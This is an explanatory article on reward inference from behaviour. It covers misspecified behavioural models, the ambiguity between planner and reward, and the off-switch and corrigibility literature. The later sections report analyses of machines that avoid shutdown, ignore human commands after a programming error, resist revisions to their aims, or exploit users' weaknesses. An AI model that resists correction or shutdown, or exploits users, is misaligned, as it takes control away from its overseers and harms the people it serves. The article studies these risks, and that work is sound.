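Errors about the dynamics can do more damage, because they can reverse a preference that is not close to indifference. Suppose a commuter values a fast crossing at 100 and a jam at −98. If the bridge is fast half the time, taking it is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 98 = 1. If it is fast 49 per cent of the time, taking it is worth 0.49 × 100 − 0.51 × 98 = −0.98.

Now suppose the true chance is 50 per cent but the commuter believes it is 49 per cent, and so takes the bridge on only 27 per cent of mornings. An analyst who assumes the commuter's belief is accurate is wrong about it by one percentage point, but infers that the bridge is worth −0.98 and recommends the ring road, even though the bridge is better by the commuter's own standards.

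The error in the bridge's value equals the error in the probability times the difference in value between a fast crossing and a jam. Each commuter in the table would value the bridge at 1 if their belief were accurate.

| Value of a fast crossing | Value of a jam | Value of the bridge at 49% | Share of bridge mornings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.98 | 72.7% |
| 3 | −1 | 0.96 | 72.3% |
| 20 | −18 | 0.62 | 65.0% |
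| 100 | −98 | −0.98 | 27.3% |

Skalse and Abate prove that the problem in the last row arises for any error in the dynamics, even in a single transition. With such an error, no behavioural model that is unaffected by S′-redistribution is ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, and this includes all three standard models. Intuitively, however small the error, there are almost opposite rewards that the analyst cannot tell apart. The 27 per cent share would also come from a commuter who values every crossing at −0.98, fast or jammed, and who really does prefer the ring road. If two rewards are a distance of 1 apart, any answer must be at least 0.5 from one of them.

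Under Skalse and Abate's formula, orthogonal, or unrelated, rewards are 0.71 apart, as in the fourth row of the first table. Skalse and Abate describe rewards at a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but at that distance the two rewards still partly agree, or one of them gives every policy the same value.

If the error in the dynamics is large, ordinary rewards can cause the same reversal. Skalse and Abate give the example of a grid with a slippery floor, where an agent that tries to go right is equally likely to move right, up-right or down-right. One reward gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move, which also averages 1 on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where the agent always moves straight, going right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

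### The discount factor

The same problem affects the discount factor γ, which analysts often choose somewhat arbitrarily. Suppose the analyst assumes γ₁ but the correct value is γ₂. Take any reward that fits the log, add γ₁x to the first half of the ring road, and subtract x from the second half, one step later. This is potential shaping, so under γ₁ the two changes cancel and the new reward fits the log equally well. Under γ₂ they leave a remainder:

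γ₁x − γ₂x = (γ₁ − γ₂)x

With γ₁ = 0.9 and γ₂ = 0.89, the ring road gains 1 in value if x = 100 and loses 1 if x = −100. We can't tell from the log which x is right, and a large enough x can make the remainder outweigh everything else in the reward. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in γ has this effect if actions affect what happens next. Their theorem covers every behavioural model that potential shaping doesn't affect, and again rules out robustness for any ε below 0.5.

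In this two-step example, a one-point error in γ changes the ranking only if x is large, but over long periods it can matter even with ordinary rewards. Suppose moving house would cost the commuter 75 now and save 1 every day from then on. With γ = 0.99, the savings are worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so moving is worthwhile. With γ = 0.98, they are worth only 50, so it isn't. If the commuter has γ = 0.98 and decides not to move, an analyst who assumes 0.99 will wrongly conclude that the daily saving is worth less than 0.75.

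### When small errors stay small

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan reach a more optimistic conclusion, but they first prove a negative result. For any dataset with continuous actions, a demonstrator can behave almost exactly as the assumed model predicts and still have a true reward very far from the inferred one.

In their example, a demonstrator chooses a number between 0 and 1, and the reward favours either low or high numbers. The demonstrator prefers low numbers but greatly overvalues a tiny region around 1. The dataset contains a single choice, which falls in that region, so the analyst infers a preference for high numbers. They consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to lie exactly where the recorded data are.

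They then prove a positive result under two assumptions. The data must determine a unique reward, described by parameters θ. The log-probability of each action must also curve downwards at a rate of at least c as θ changes, a condition called strong log-concavity. The expected squared error in the inferred parameters then satisfies

E[ ‖θ_inferred − θ_true‖² ] ≤ (2/c) × E[ KL(demonstrator, model) ]

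The average on the right is over the states the demonstrator visits.

The KL divergence is 0.00416 for the commuter who believes the chance of a fast crossing is 40 per cent. If the analyst knows that a jam is worth 0 and a fast crossing is worth between −3 and 3, then c is about 0.0285, and the bound on the error is √(2 × 0.00416 / 0.0285), or 0.54. The actual error is 2 − 1.6 = 0.4, so the theorem gives a useful guarantee here.

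It gives no guarantee if the value of a jam is also unknown. When p = 0.5, fast and jammed values of (2, 0) then predict the same behaviour as (1, 1), so the reward is not unique and c is 0. The two assumptions rule out exactly the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate's examples depend on. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate uniqueness, and that it is unclear how often strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which strong log-concavity fails, because moving up is optimal for low and high values of the parameter but not for values in between.

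They also bound the KL divergence for two particular errors:

Wrong dynamics: KL ≤ 2 |A| R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²

Wrong discount factor: KL ≤ 2 |A| R_max |γ₁ − γ₂| / [(1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)]

|A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest absolute reward, and Δ is the largest total difference in transition probabilities for any state and action. These bounds are often too loose to be useful. With two actions, R_max = 1, γ = 0.9 and a one-point error in a probability (so Δ = 0.02), the first bound is 8, which allows almost completely different behaviour.

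The experiments were more encouraging. In three gridworlds, simulated demonstrators underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, or cared too little about the future. In Lunar Lander, others misjudged the power of the thrusters or were still learning to play. In each case, small differences in behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward.

The researchers also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander and trained a clone on the combined recordings. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers treated the clone as the true demonstrator and tested models that mixed its behaviour with near-optimal play. The error in the reward fell as the models included more of the clone's behaviour, and there was no sign that a small error in the model could cause a very large error in the reward.

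Each of these tests had only one unknown number, such as the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. The results support improving behavioural models when the form of the reward is already well understood, but they don't show what happens in the more difficult case where many different rewards fit the same behaviour.

### Do the extreme cases matter?

The negative theorems are about the worst case over all rewards, and one can again reply that few people have such extreme tastes. If both values lie between −3 and 3, a one-point error about the commuter's belief changes the inferred value of the bridge by at most 0.06.

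A prior can have a similar effect without setting a hard limit. Suppose the values of a fast crossing and a jam are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 2. A one-point error can reverse a true bridge value of 1 only if the two values differ by more than 100, which is 35 standard deviations of their difference. With a ten-point error, a difference of 10 is enough, or 3.5 standard deviations. Sensible priors therefore make small errors much safer but protect less against the larger mistakes people commonly make about probabilities.

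Skalse and Abate accept this reply in principle. Suppose the true reward has a 95 per cent chance of belonging to a restricted set, the algorithm chooses a reward from that set whenever one fits, and the model is ε-robust within the set. The inferred reward is then within ε of the truth with at least 95 per cent probability. In their 2023 paper, they give the example of restricting the set to rewards that are nonzero for only one transition. For these rewards, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal, so an error in it can be harmless.

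It is hard to make sure that the restricted set contains the true reward. A commuter who could be fired for arriving late, for example, may really have an extreme dislike of traffic jams. An analyst who ruled out extreme dislikes would avoid absurd conclusions about most commuters but make a serious mistake about this one. Behaviour recorded in a single environment may not reveal the mistake, because a milder reward can fit that behaviour equally well.

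### Being wrong about the available options

An analyst can also be wrong about which options the demonstrator considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts without noticing a cheaper, larger one in dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

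They tested such errors in four simulated grids containing lava. The simulated person demonstrated the best path from one set of options, while the robot assumed the person was choosing from another set and updated its beliefs with the Boltzmann rule. The table shows the average loss in return from assuming the wrong set instead of the right one. "Best option" means the best in either set.

| Could the person choose the best option? | Options the robot assumed | Average loss |
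|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too few | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too many | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| No | Too many | 0.228 |
| No | Some missing, some extra | 2.059 |

Freedman and colleagues prove that the losses from assuming too few options and too many cancel exactly in expectation if the person would make the same choice from the true set of options as from the assumed one, and the robot is equally likely to mistake either set for the other. In their experiments, the robot was overconfident when it assumed too few options and underconfident by the same amount when it assumed too many.

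The last row has the highest average because of a few very large losses, of up to 24.7. The median loss was zero in every row. Suppose the commuter drives a van that is too tall for the bridge and the tunnel, and takes the ring road because the ferry is even slower. An analyst who knows about the bridge and tunnel but has forgotten the ferry sees the commuter choose the slowest of three routes, and would naturally conclude that the commuter likes slow journeys, which is the opposite of the truth.

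Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming too many options. A robot that included the ferry would see that the commuter had rejected something even slower. But the peanut mistake also comes from assuming too many options, so this advice reduces the worst errors but doesn't remove the ordinary ones. The experiments mostly used randomly generated sets, with 24 cases for each row, and don't show which errors are common with real people.

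### How a posterior becomes confident in the wrong reward

One might expect a Bayesian analysis to express its doubts through a wide posterior. However, the posterior only represents uncertainty within the assumed model. For a repeated choice like the commuter's, after n observations the log of the posterior odds between two rewards is approximately

n × [ KL(π, π₂) − KL(π, π₁) ] + log of the prior odds

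π is the demonstrator's real behaviour, and π₁ and π₂ are the behaviours that the model predicts for the two rewards. As n grows, the posterior concentrates on the reward whose predictions are closest to the real behaviour. If the model is wrong, this need not be the true reward.

For example, take the commuter with a believed chance of 40 per cent. After 100 mornings, the analyst's 95 per cent interval for the value of a fast crossing runs from about 0.75 to 2.45, which includes the true value of 2. After 10,000 mornings, the additional data have narrowed the interval to 1.52 to 1.68, which excludes the true value.

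The error can be much larger. Suppose the analyst considers two rewards equally likely. In the first, a fast crossing is worth 100 and a jam −98; in the second, they are worth 98 and −100. The first is true, but the commuter believes the bridge is fast 49 per cent of the time, while the analyst assumes the commuter believes 50. If the commuter takes the bridge on 3 of the first 10 mornings, the posterior probability of the false reward is 98 per cent. If the commuter has taken it on 27 mornings after 100, the odds in favour of the false reward are about 10²⁰ to 1. Checking the model's predictions wouldn't reveal the problem, because under the false reward the model predicts that the commuter takes the bridge 27 per cent of the time, which matches the observations.

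The posterior reflects the uncertainty better if the analyst also treats the commuter's belief as unknown. If beliefs of 49 and 50 per cent are equally likely beforehand, each reward has a probability of about one half after the same 100 mornings. But this only works for errors the analyst has thought to include.

Similar problems arise in Bayesian inference more generally. As Hong and colleagues note, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan showed in 2015 that two similar models can lead to opposite conclusions, while Sprungk showed in 2020 that inference is stable under a different measure of the distance between models.

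Chan and colleagues found that analysts inferred rewards far less accurately when they wrongly treated biased demonstrators as Boltzmann-rational than when they modelled the biases correctly. In one of their gridworlds, a short-sighted demonstrator walked to a reward at the bottom because a better one at the top was too far away to notice. An analyst using the Boltzmann model could explain this only by concluding that the bottom reward was not much worse than the top one.

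### Research since 2025

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes behavioural misspecification, where people don't choose as the model assumes, from statistical misspecification, where the chosen functions can't represent the correct policy or Q-values. A more flexible neural network can reduce statistical misspecification. When the behavioural model is wrong, the method still has a well-defined reward to estimate, but that reward may not be the demonstrator's.

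*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) depends less on an assumed model of the demonstrator. It proposes collecting behaviour on tasks with known rewards and learning directly from it how to infer rewards. Shah and colleagues also used known rewards, but to learn how the demonstrator plans. The newer method still has to assume that people behave similarly in the tasks where the reward is unknown.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies uncertainty about an agent's whole model of the world, including its rewards. It examines which actions the agent might take in a new situation under any explanation consistent with its past behaviour. For the commuter who might hold a false belief or dislike the bridge, such an analysis would keep both roads as possible choices after the city publishes accurate traffic figures.

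## Can human values be learned by watching what people do?

If machines are to learn what people want in general, a mistake could do much more harm than one about a single commuter's taste in roads. Stuart Russell, who posed the IRL problem in 1998, has proposed three principles for building AI that depend on this kind of learning. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives them roughly as follows.

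1. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. The evidence about them comes ultimately from what people do.

In an earlier version for Scientific American, Russell wrote about human values instead of preferences. In the mathematics, a reward function stands for both.

Russell offers these principles to replace the "standard model" of AI, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective. People can seldom write down their objectives completely and correctly, and a capable machine may pursue a faulty objective in harmful ways. Russell's example is a social media algorithm that maximises clicks and learns to make its users more predictable.

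The formal version is an assistance game, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). A human and a robot share payoffs, but only the human knows what they are. The robot starts with a prior over the payoffs and updates it as the two interact. Unlike in ordinary IRL, the human knows that the robot is learning and may try to teach it. For example, a commuter might take the bridge on a day when the ring road is slightly better, to show the robot that they generally prefer the bridge.

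Bajgar and colleagues see Bayesian IRL as a way to put the principles into practice, where the prior represents the initial uncertainty and the demonstrations are the behaviour. Offline IRL leaves out the interaction. This matters because, as Russell points out, a machine that can't learn any more can plan for the average reward as if it were certain of that reward.

### One behaviour, many planners and rewards

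The third principle assumes that behaviour contains enough information about preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it doesn't, even if the analyst knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. They describe a person with a reward R and a planner p, which is their term for a behavioural model. The planner turns any reward into a policy and contains all the person's biases and errors. Behaviour reveals only the result:

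p(R) = π

Any reward is consistent with any policy π, because a person's planner could ignore the reward and return π regardless. Observing the person in more environments doesn't help, since π already includes what they would do there. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

Without further assumptions, a machine can't even limit its worst possible loss very well. Whatever policy it chooses, some reward would make it lose at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward. Suppose each road could be worth anything from −1 to 1. Taking the wrong road can then lose as much as 2, and even the safest policy, tossing a coin, can lose 1.

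Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler explanations, as scientists usually do with this kind of problem, doesn't solve it here. All the following pairs fit the behaviour of a commuter who takes the bridge every morning.

| Planner | Reward | What a machine maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
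| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the observed action, 0 for others | Always take the bridge |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the observed action, 0 for others | Never take the bridge |
| Sensible planner | Likes fast crossings | Look for a fast crossing |
| Sensible planner with its aim reversed | Dislikes fast crossings | Look for a traffic jam |

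The first three pairs are called degenerate because they only restate the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They show that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any pair can be.

1. Take the simplest pair that fits. Applying its planner to its reward gives the policy, so a program for the policy needs to be only slightly longer than the program for this pair.
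2. A few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs.
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair.

The pair in the last row of the table reverses the signs of both the planner and the reward. This takes very little code, so the reversed pair is about as complex as the sensible one.

These results depend on the programming language, because one could design a language in which the sensible pair has a one-character program. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. They also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

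### Does simplicity really fail?

All five pairs predict the same behaviour, so data can't change their relative probabilities. Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves a pair's probability. A pair that needs 10 more bits than another stays about 1,000 times less probable.

The proof shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, but not that they are simpler than the sensible pair. Suppose the sensible pair is the shortest way to generate the person's behaviour. A program for a degenerate pair would then have to generate the behaviour in the same way and add a few lines, so simplicity would slightly favour the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible pair is much more complex, but they label this a conjecture and give three informal arguments for it.

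One argument is that human biases are complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This is weak support because any program that reproduces the behaviour must include these details, whichever pair it represents.

A better argument is that people disagree about what counts as a bias. In one study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people changed their minds about which of two choices was rational. So the behaviour alone doesn't seem to determine what counts as a bias. If 1,000 different pairs of planner and reward each look sensible to somebody, picking out a typical one takes about 10 bits, even given the shortest program for the behaviour.

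The remaining argument is that people have searched for a simple method for a very long time without finding one. But physicists haven't found a complete theory of physics either, and few would conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. Physicists could also construct degenerate theories, such as one whose initial state lists everything that will ever happen and whose laws do nothing. They can often rule out a bad theory with a new experiment, whereas planner-reward pairs that fit the whole policy predict the same behaviour in every possible experiment.

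The reversed pair is the strongest part of the case because it doesn't depend on the conjecture. Simplicity gives almost no reason to conclude that a person seeks what they want rather than the opposite. However, the extra assumption that people tend to do what is good for them is enough to rule out the reversed pair. The degenerate pairs are harder to exclude completely, because even if an analyst bans all three, a mixture that uses one of them in some states and another elsewhere will still fit the behaviour.

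### Adding assumptions about what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that analysts need normative assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as reasonable behaviour. They point out that people routinely judge each other's preferences and often agree, so people must share such assumptions. Methods that learn a demonstrator's biases also rely on these assumptions, because they either use tasks with known rewards or assume that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

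Some assumptions concern how the person reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently. Alice calls, which is the right choice if she wants money and expects to win, or if she wants to flatter Bob by losing and expects him to have the better hand. The same action therefore fits two exactly opposite rewards. If we could read Alice's algorithm, we might see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when those chances are good or bad. But this works only if we know what the parts of the algorithm represent, and a human brain has no labelled variables.

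Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, compare normative assumptions to labelled examples in machine learning. One assumption might be that someone red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is bad. Others might be that moral values matter more than tastes, or that a person would like to be free of unconscious prejudices. Nobody could write a complete list by hand, so they expect developers to try some assumptions, see what the system does and revise them. Until the developers finish, the system has the wrong aims, and a powerful system might resist the revisions.

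### Asking people what they want

What people say is also evidence, and it can help separate tastes from beliefs, as in the earlier example of asking the commuter to compare completed trips. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which an analyst infers from choices. Neither is fully reliable, because people often don't say what they really want and their choices include mistakes. Gorman and Armstrong describe how Netflix began with users' ratings but found viewing behaviour more useful for its business. They also cite an experiment with "negative engagement", in which people clicked more because they couldn't find what they were looking for. An algorithm that treated those clicks as preferences would make the search harder.

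They illustrate the danger with a simulated video service that chooses one of 1,000 videos for a user each day. Each video has five features that can match the user's preferences, such as genre, and five that can exploit weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. The probability that the user watches to the end is

exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R is the mismatch with the user's preferences and Δ_p the mismatch with their weaknesses. Only a good match with preferences benefits the user, who gains 10 − 100 Δ_R² from watching compared with doing something else.

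A system that knew everything about the user and maximised completed videos got the user to finish a video 77 per cent of the time, but left the user worse off by about 2.4 on average. A system that chose the video the user would like best had a completion rate of 46 per cent and left the user better off by about 3. Whether the first system leaves the user worse off depends on the value assumed for the user's other activities, but the gap between the systems comes from their different aims.

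Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is safer for a system to know people's values than their irrationalities, and that it should learn values directly instead of learning biases first and then inferring values from behaviour. This counts against using learned models of bias in a system whose aims are not yet right. For example, a navigation company that knew which commuters give in to the bakery could correct for that weakness when inferring their preferences, but it could also exploit it by charging the bakery to route more of them past the shop.

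### Why uncertainty might keep a machine correctable

Russell's second principle has a further purpose. A machine that is sure of its objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the objective when off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how uncertainty about the objective can remove this reason.

A robot is considering an action worth U to the human, but doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and let the human decide. If π(U) is the probability that the human allows the action, the robot's gain from deferring, compared with its next best option, is

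Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0)

A perfectly rational human allows the action exactly when U is positive. Deferring then avoids every harmful action and keeps every beneficial one, so Δ is never negative. Δ is positive if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing from deferring, and does worse by deferring if the human ever makes the wrong choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

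When the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain becomes

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(correction)

Here π′(U) measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the value of the action, and a correction is any decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if corrections were made at random. For μ = 1 and a Boltzmann-rational human with β = 1, Δ is about −0.1 when σ = 1 and about 0.6 when σ = 3.

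Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but accomplish less, and this loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### How much is deference worth to the commuter?

Suppose a navigation system proposes the bridge, and the commuter can overrule it and take the ring road, which is worth 0. Before any observations, the bridge is equally likely to be worth 1, 0 or −1. After the commuter takes the bridge on eight of ten mornings, the probabilities are 0.856, 0.142 and 0.002. The table gives the system's gain from deferring.

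| | Perfectly rational commuter | Commuter with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any observations | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| After ten mornings | 0.002 | −0.23 |

The incentive to defer nearly disappears as the system learns. Even with a perfectly rational commuter, the system would do better not to ask if asking reduced the reward by more than 0.002. If a fast crossing saves 20 minutes and is worth 2, then 0.002 is equivalent to about one second of the commuter's time.

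With β = 1, the value used to calculate the posterior, the commuter would wrongly reject a good bridge trip 27 per cent of the time, so the system does better by not asking. Asking breaks even only when β is about 6, where the commuter decides correctly 99.8 per cent of the time. In *The Off-Switch Game*'s terms, the system is now too confident relative to how often the commuter errs.

Higher stakes can restore the incentive to defer, provided the system assigns some probability to a large loss. In the earlier case, the bridge has a new feature, and there is a 0.2 per cent chance that the commuter dislikes it enough to reduce the reward by 1,000. Deferring is then worth about 0.85 with a rational commuter and 0.62 with β = 1, because even an unreliable commuter would almost certainly object to a loss that large.

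Later work found more conditions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave the off switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty isn't always enough, as the table shows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a robot may avoid shutdown even when the human is rational and both have the same goal, because they have different information. If the navigation system has information that the bridge is clear but the commuter has heard an outdated warning, even a perfectly rational commuter would overrule the system by mistake.

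Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that a robot with other ways to learn about U might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of such alternatives as a condition for deference, alongside well-calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human. It also describes an approach by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that doesn't require uncertainty about the objective. His approach gives the agent incomplete preferences, so that it has no preference between longer and shorter runs.

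### What if the machine's prior or model is wrong?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the argument for deference is that many agents would want to comply with a shutdown request because it is a credible warning. The exceptions are agents that don't care about human preferences or are badly confused about them, and those are the cases where an off switch is most needed.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of how a programming error can mislead a machine. The machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In 10 per cent of cases, the programmers get a sign wrong, and the machine calculates 2 + 52θ instead. It then values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that action whatever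 the human says.

This leads to a loss of 50 in 5 per cent of cases, or 2.5 on average. No instructions from the human can make up for it, because the best possible outcome is only 2. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, since the faulty machine assigns no benefit to obeying. More evidence about θ doesn't help either, because the error is in how the machine turns θ into a reward.

Carey also tests some remedies. If a separate mechanism forces the machine to shut down on command, the expected value rises to 0.9, but the improvement disappears if the machine can avoid the situations in which the mechanism works. A large reward for shutting down makes the machine shut down even when nothing is wrong. Giving it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing works if avoiding the button slightly reduces its reward, but fails if avoiding the button slightly increases it.

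The 10 per cent error rate is invented, so the example shows what could happen but not how likely it is. Carey says that a wrong prior could have the same effect, and the commuter case shows how. Suppose the analyst leaves out the possibility that the commuter dislikes the bridge. The system would then interpret every objection as a slip, so deferring to a perfectly rational commuter would gain exactly 0, and deferring to anyone less reliable would lose something.

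A wrong behavioural model can do even more damage. A system that accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair would infer that the commuter dislikes the bridge and approves only bad proposals. It would calculate an expected loss of 0.856 from letting the commuter decide, and would take "no" as evidence that the proposal was good.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem still holds, but it assumes that the machine's beliefs are sound. Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever have an error-free model of human behaviour, and suggest that guaranteeing accurate inferences in the real world may be prohibitively difficult. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that would work even if the prior or the reward were wrong. The machine must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, and Carey leaves open how to achieve that.

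### What Google learned from 110 million trips

In practice, IRL has worked best for narrow preferences. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) is the original report on the route-preference model mentioned in the first section. The researchers inferred a reward for each road segment from trips people took using the app's navigation. They compared the resulting routes with those from a hand-tuned formula based on travel time and penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads.

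The reported improvement of 16 to 24 per cent is in how often the recommended route exactly matched the one the person took. Worldwide, exact matches for car trips rose from about 43 to 50 per cent. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which the researchers tested only in selected cities, they rose from 45 to 56 per cent. This is a large gain in predicting behaviour, but it doesn't directly show that people were happier with the routes. Some drivers presumably followed a route because the app had suggested it.

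Most of the model's 360 million parameters are separate adjustments to the reward for individual road segments. In tests on car trips in nine cities, a neural network without these adjustments raised exact matches from 42.7 to 46.3 per cent, and adding them raised the figure to 50.3 per cent. Some of the adjustments correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate never closes. The model learned a large positive reward for that segment. This correction improves the recommended routes, but it does not show that drivers value that road for its own sake.

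The choice of behavioural model made little difference. With the full reward model, a Boltzmann-style planner matched 49.9 per cent of car trips, maximum entropy 50.1 per cent, and the researchers' own combination of the two 50.3 per cent. Predictive accuracy is therefore little help in working out how people plan. The researchers acknowledge that their model inevitably learns some rewards that don't reflect users' true preferences.

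The system also produces a single reward estimate rather than a posterior. According to Bajgar and colleagues, this is generally true of real-world IRL, including in robotics and autonomous driving. These applications follow Russell's third principle but not the second. This may be acceptable for route recommendations, because drivers can ignore a bad suggestion.

### How language models learn what people value

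Developers of large language models mostly convey values in other ways. The models first learn to predict text, much of it written by people. This resembles behavioural cloning and infers no reward. People or other models then compare pairs of responses, and developers often fit a reward to these choices using the Boltzmann rule for two options. Some developers also write a constitution, a document that sets out how the model should behave, and use it in training.

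Learning from comparisons still infers values from behaviour, but the behaviour is a judgement someone makes on request. It has some of the same weaknesses. For example, a reviewer who mistakes confidence for accuracy will prefer a confident wrong answer, and the fitted reward will then favour confidence.

A constitution can state normative assumptions directly, for example that people want accurate answers even when they would choose flattering ones. But because it is a statement of preferences, it can omit values that its writers overlooked or couldn't put into words. Recorded behaviour could help reveal these omissions, although someone would still have to decide which differences between the behaviour and the constitution reflect values and which reflect mistakes.
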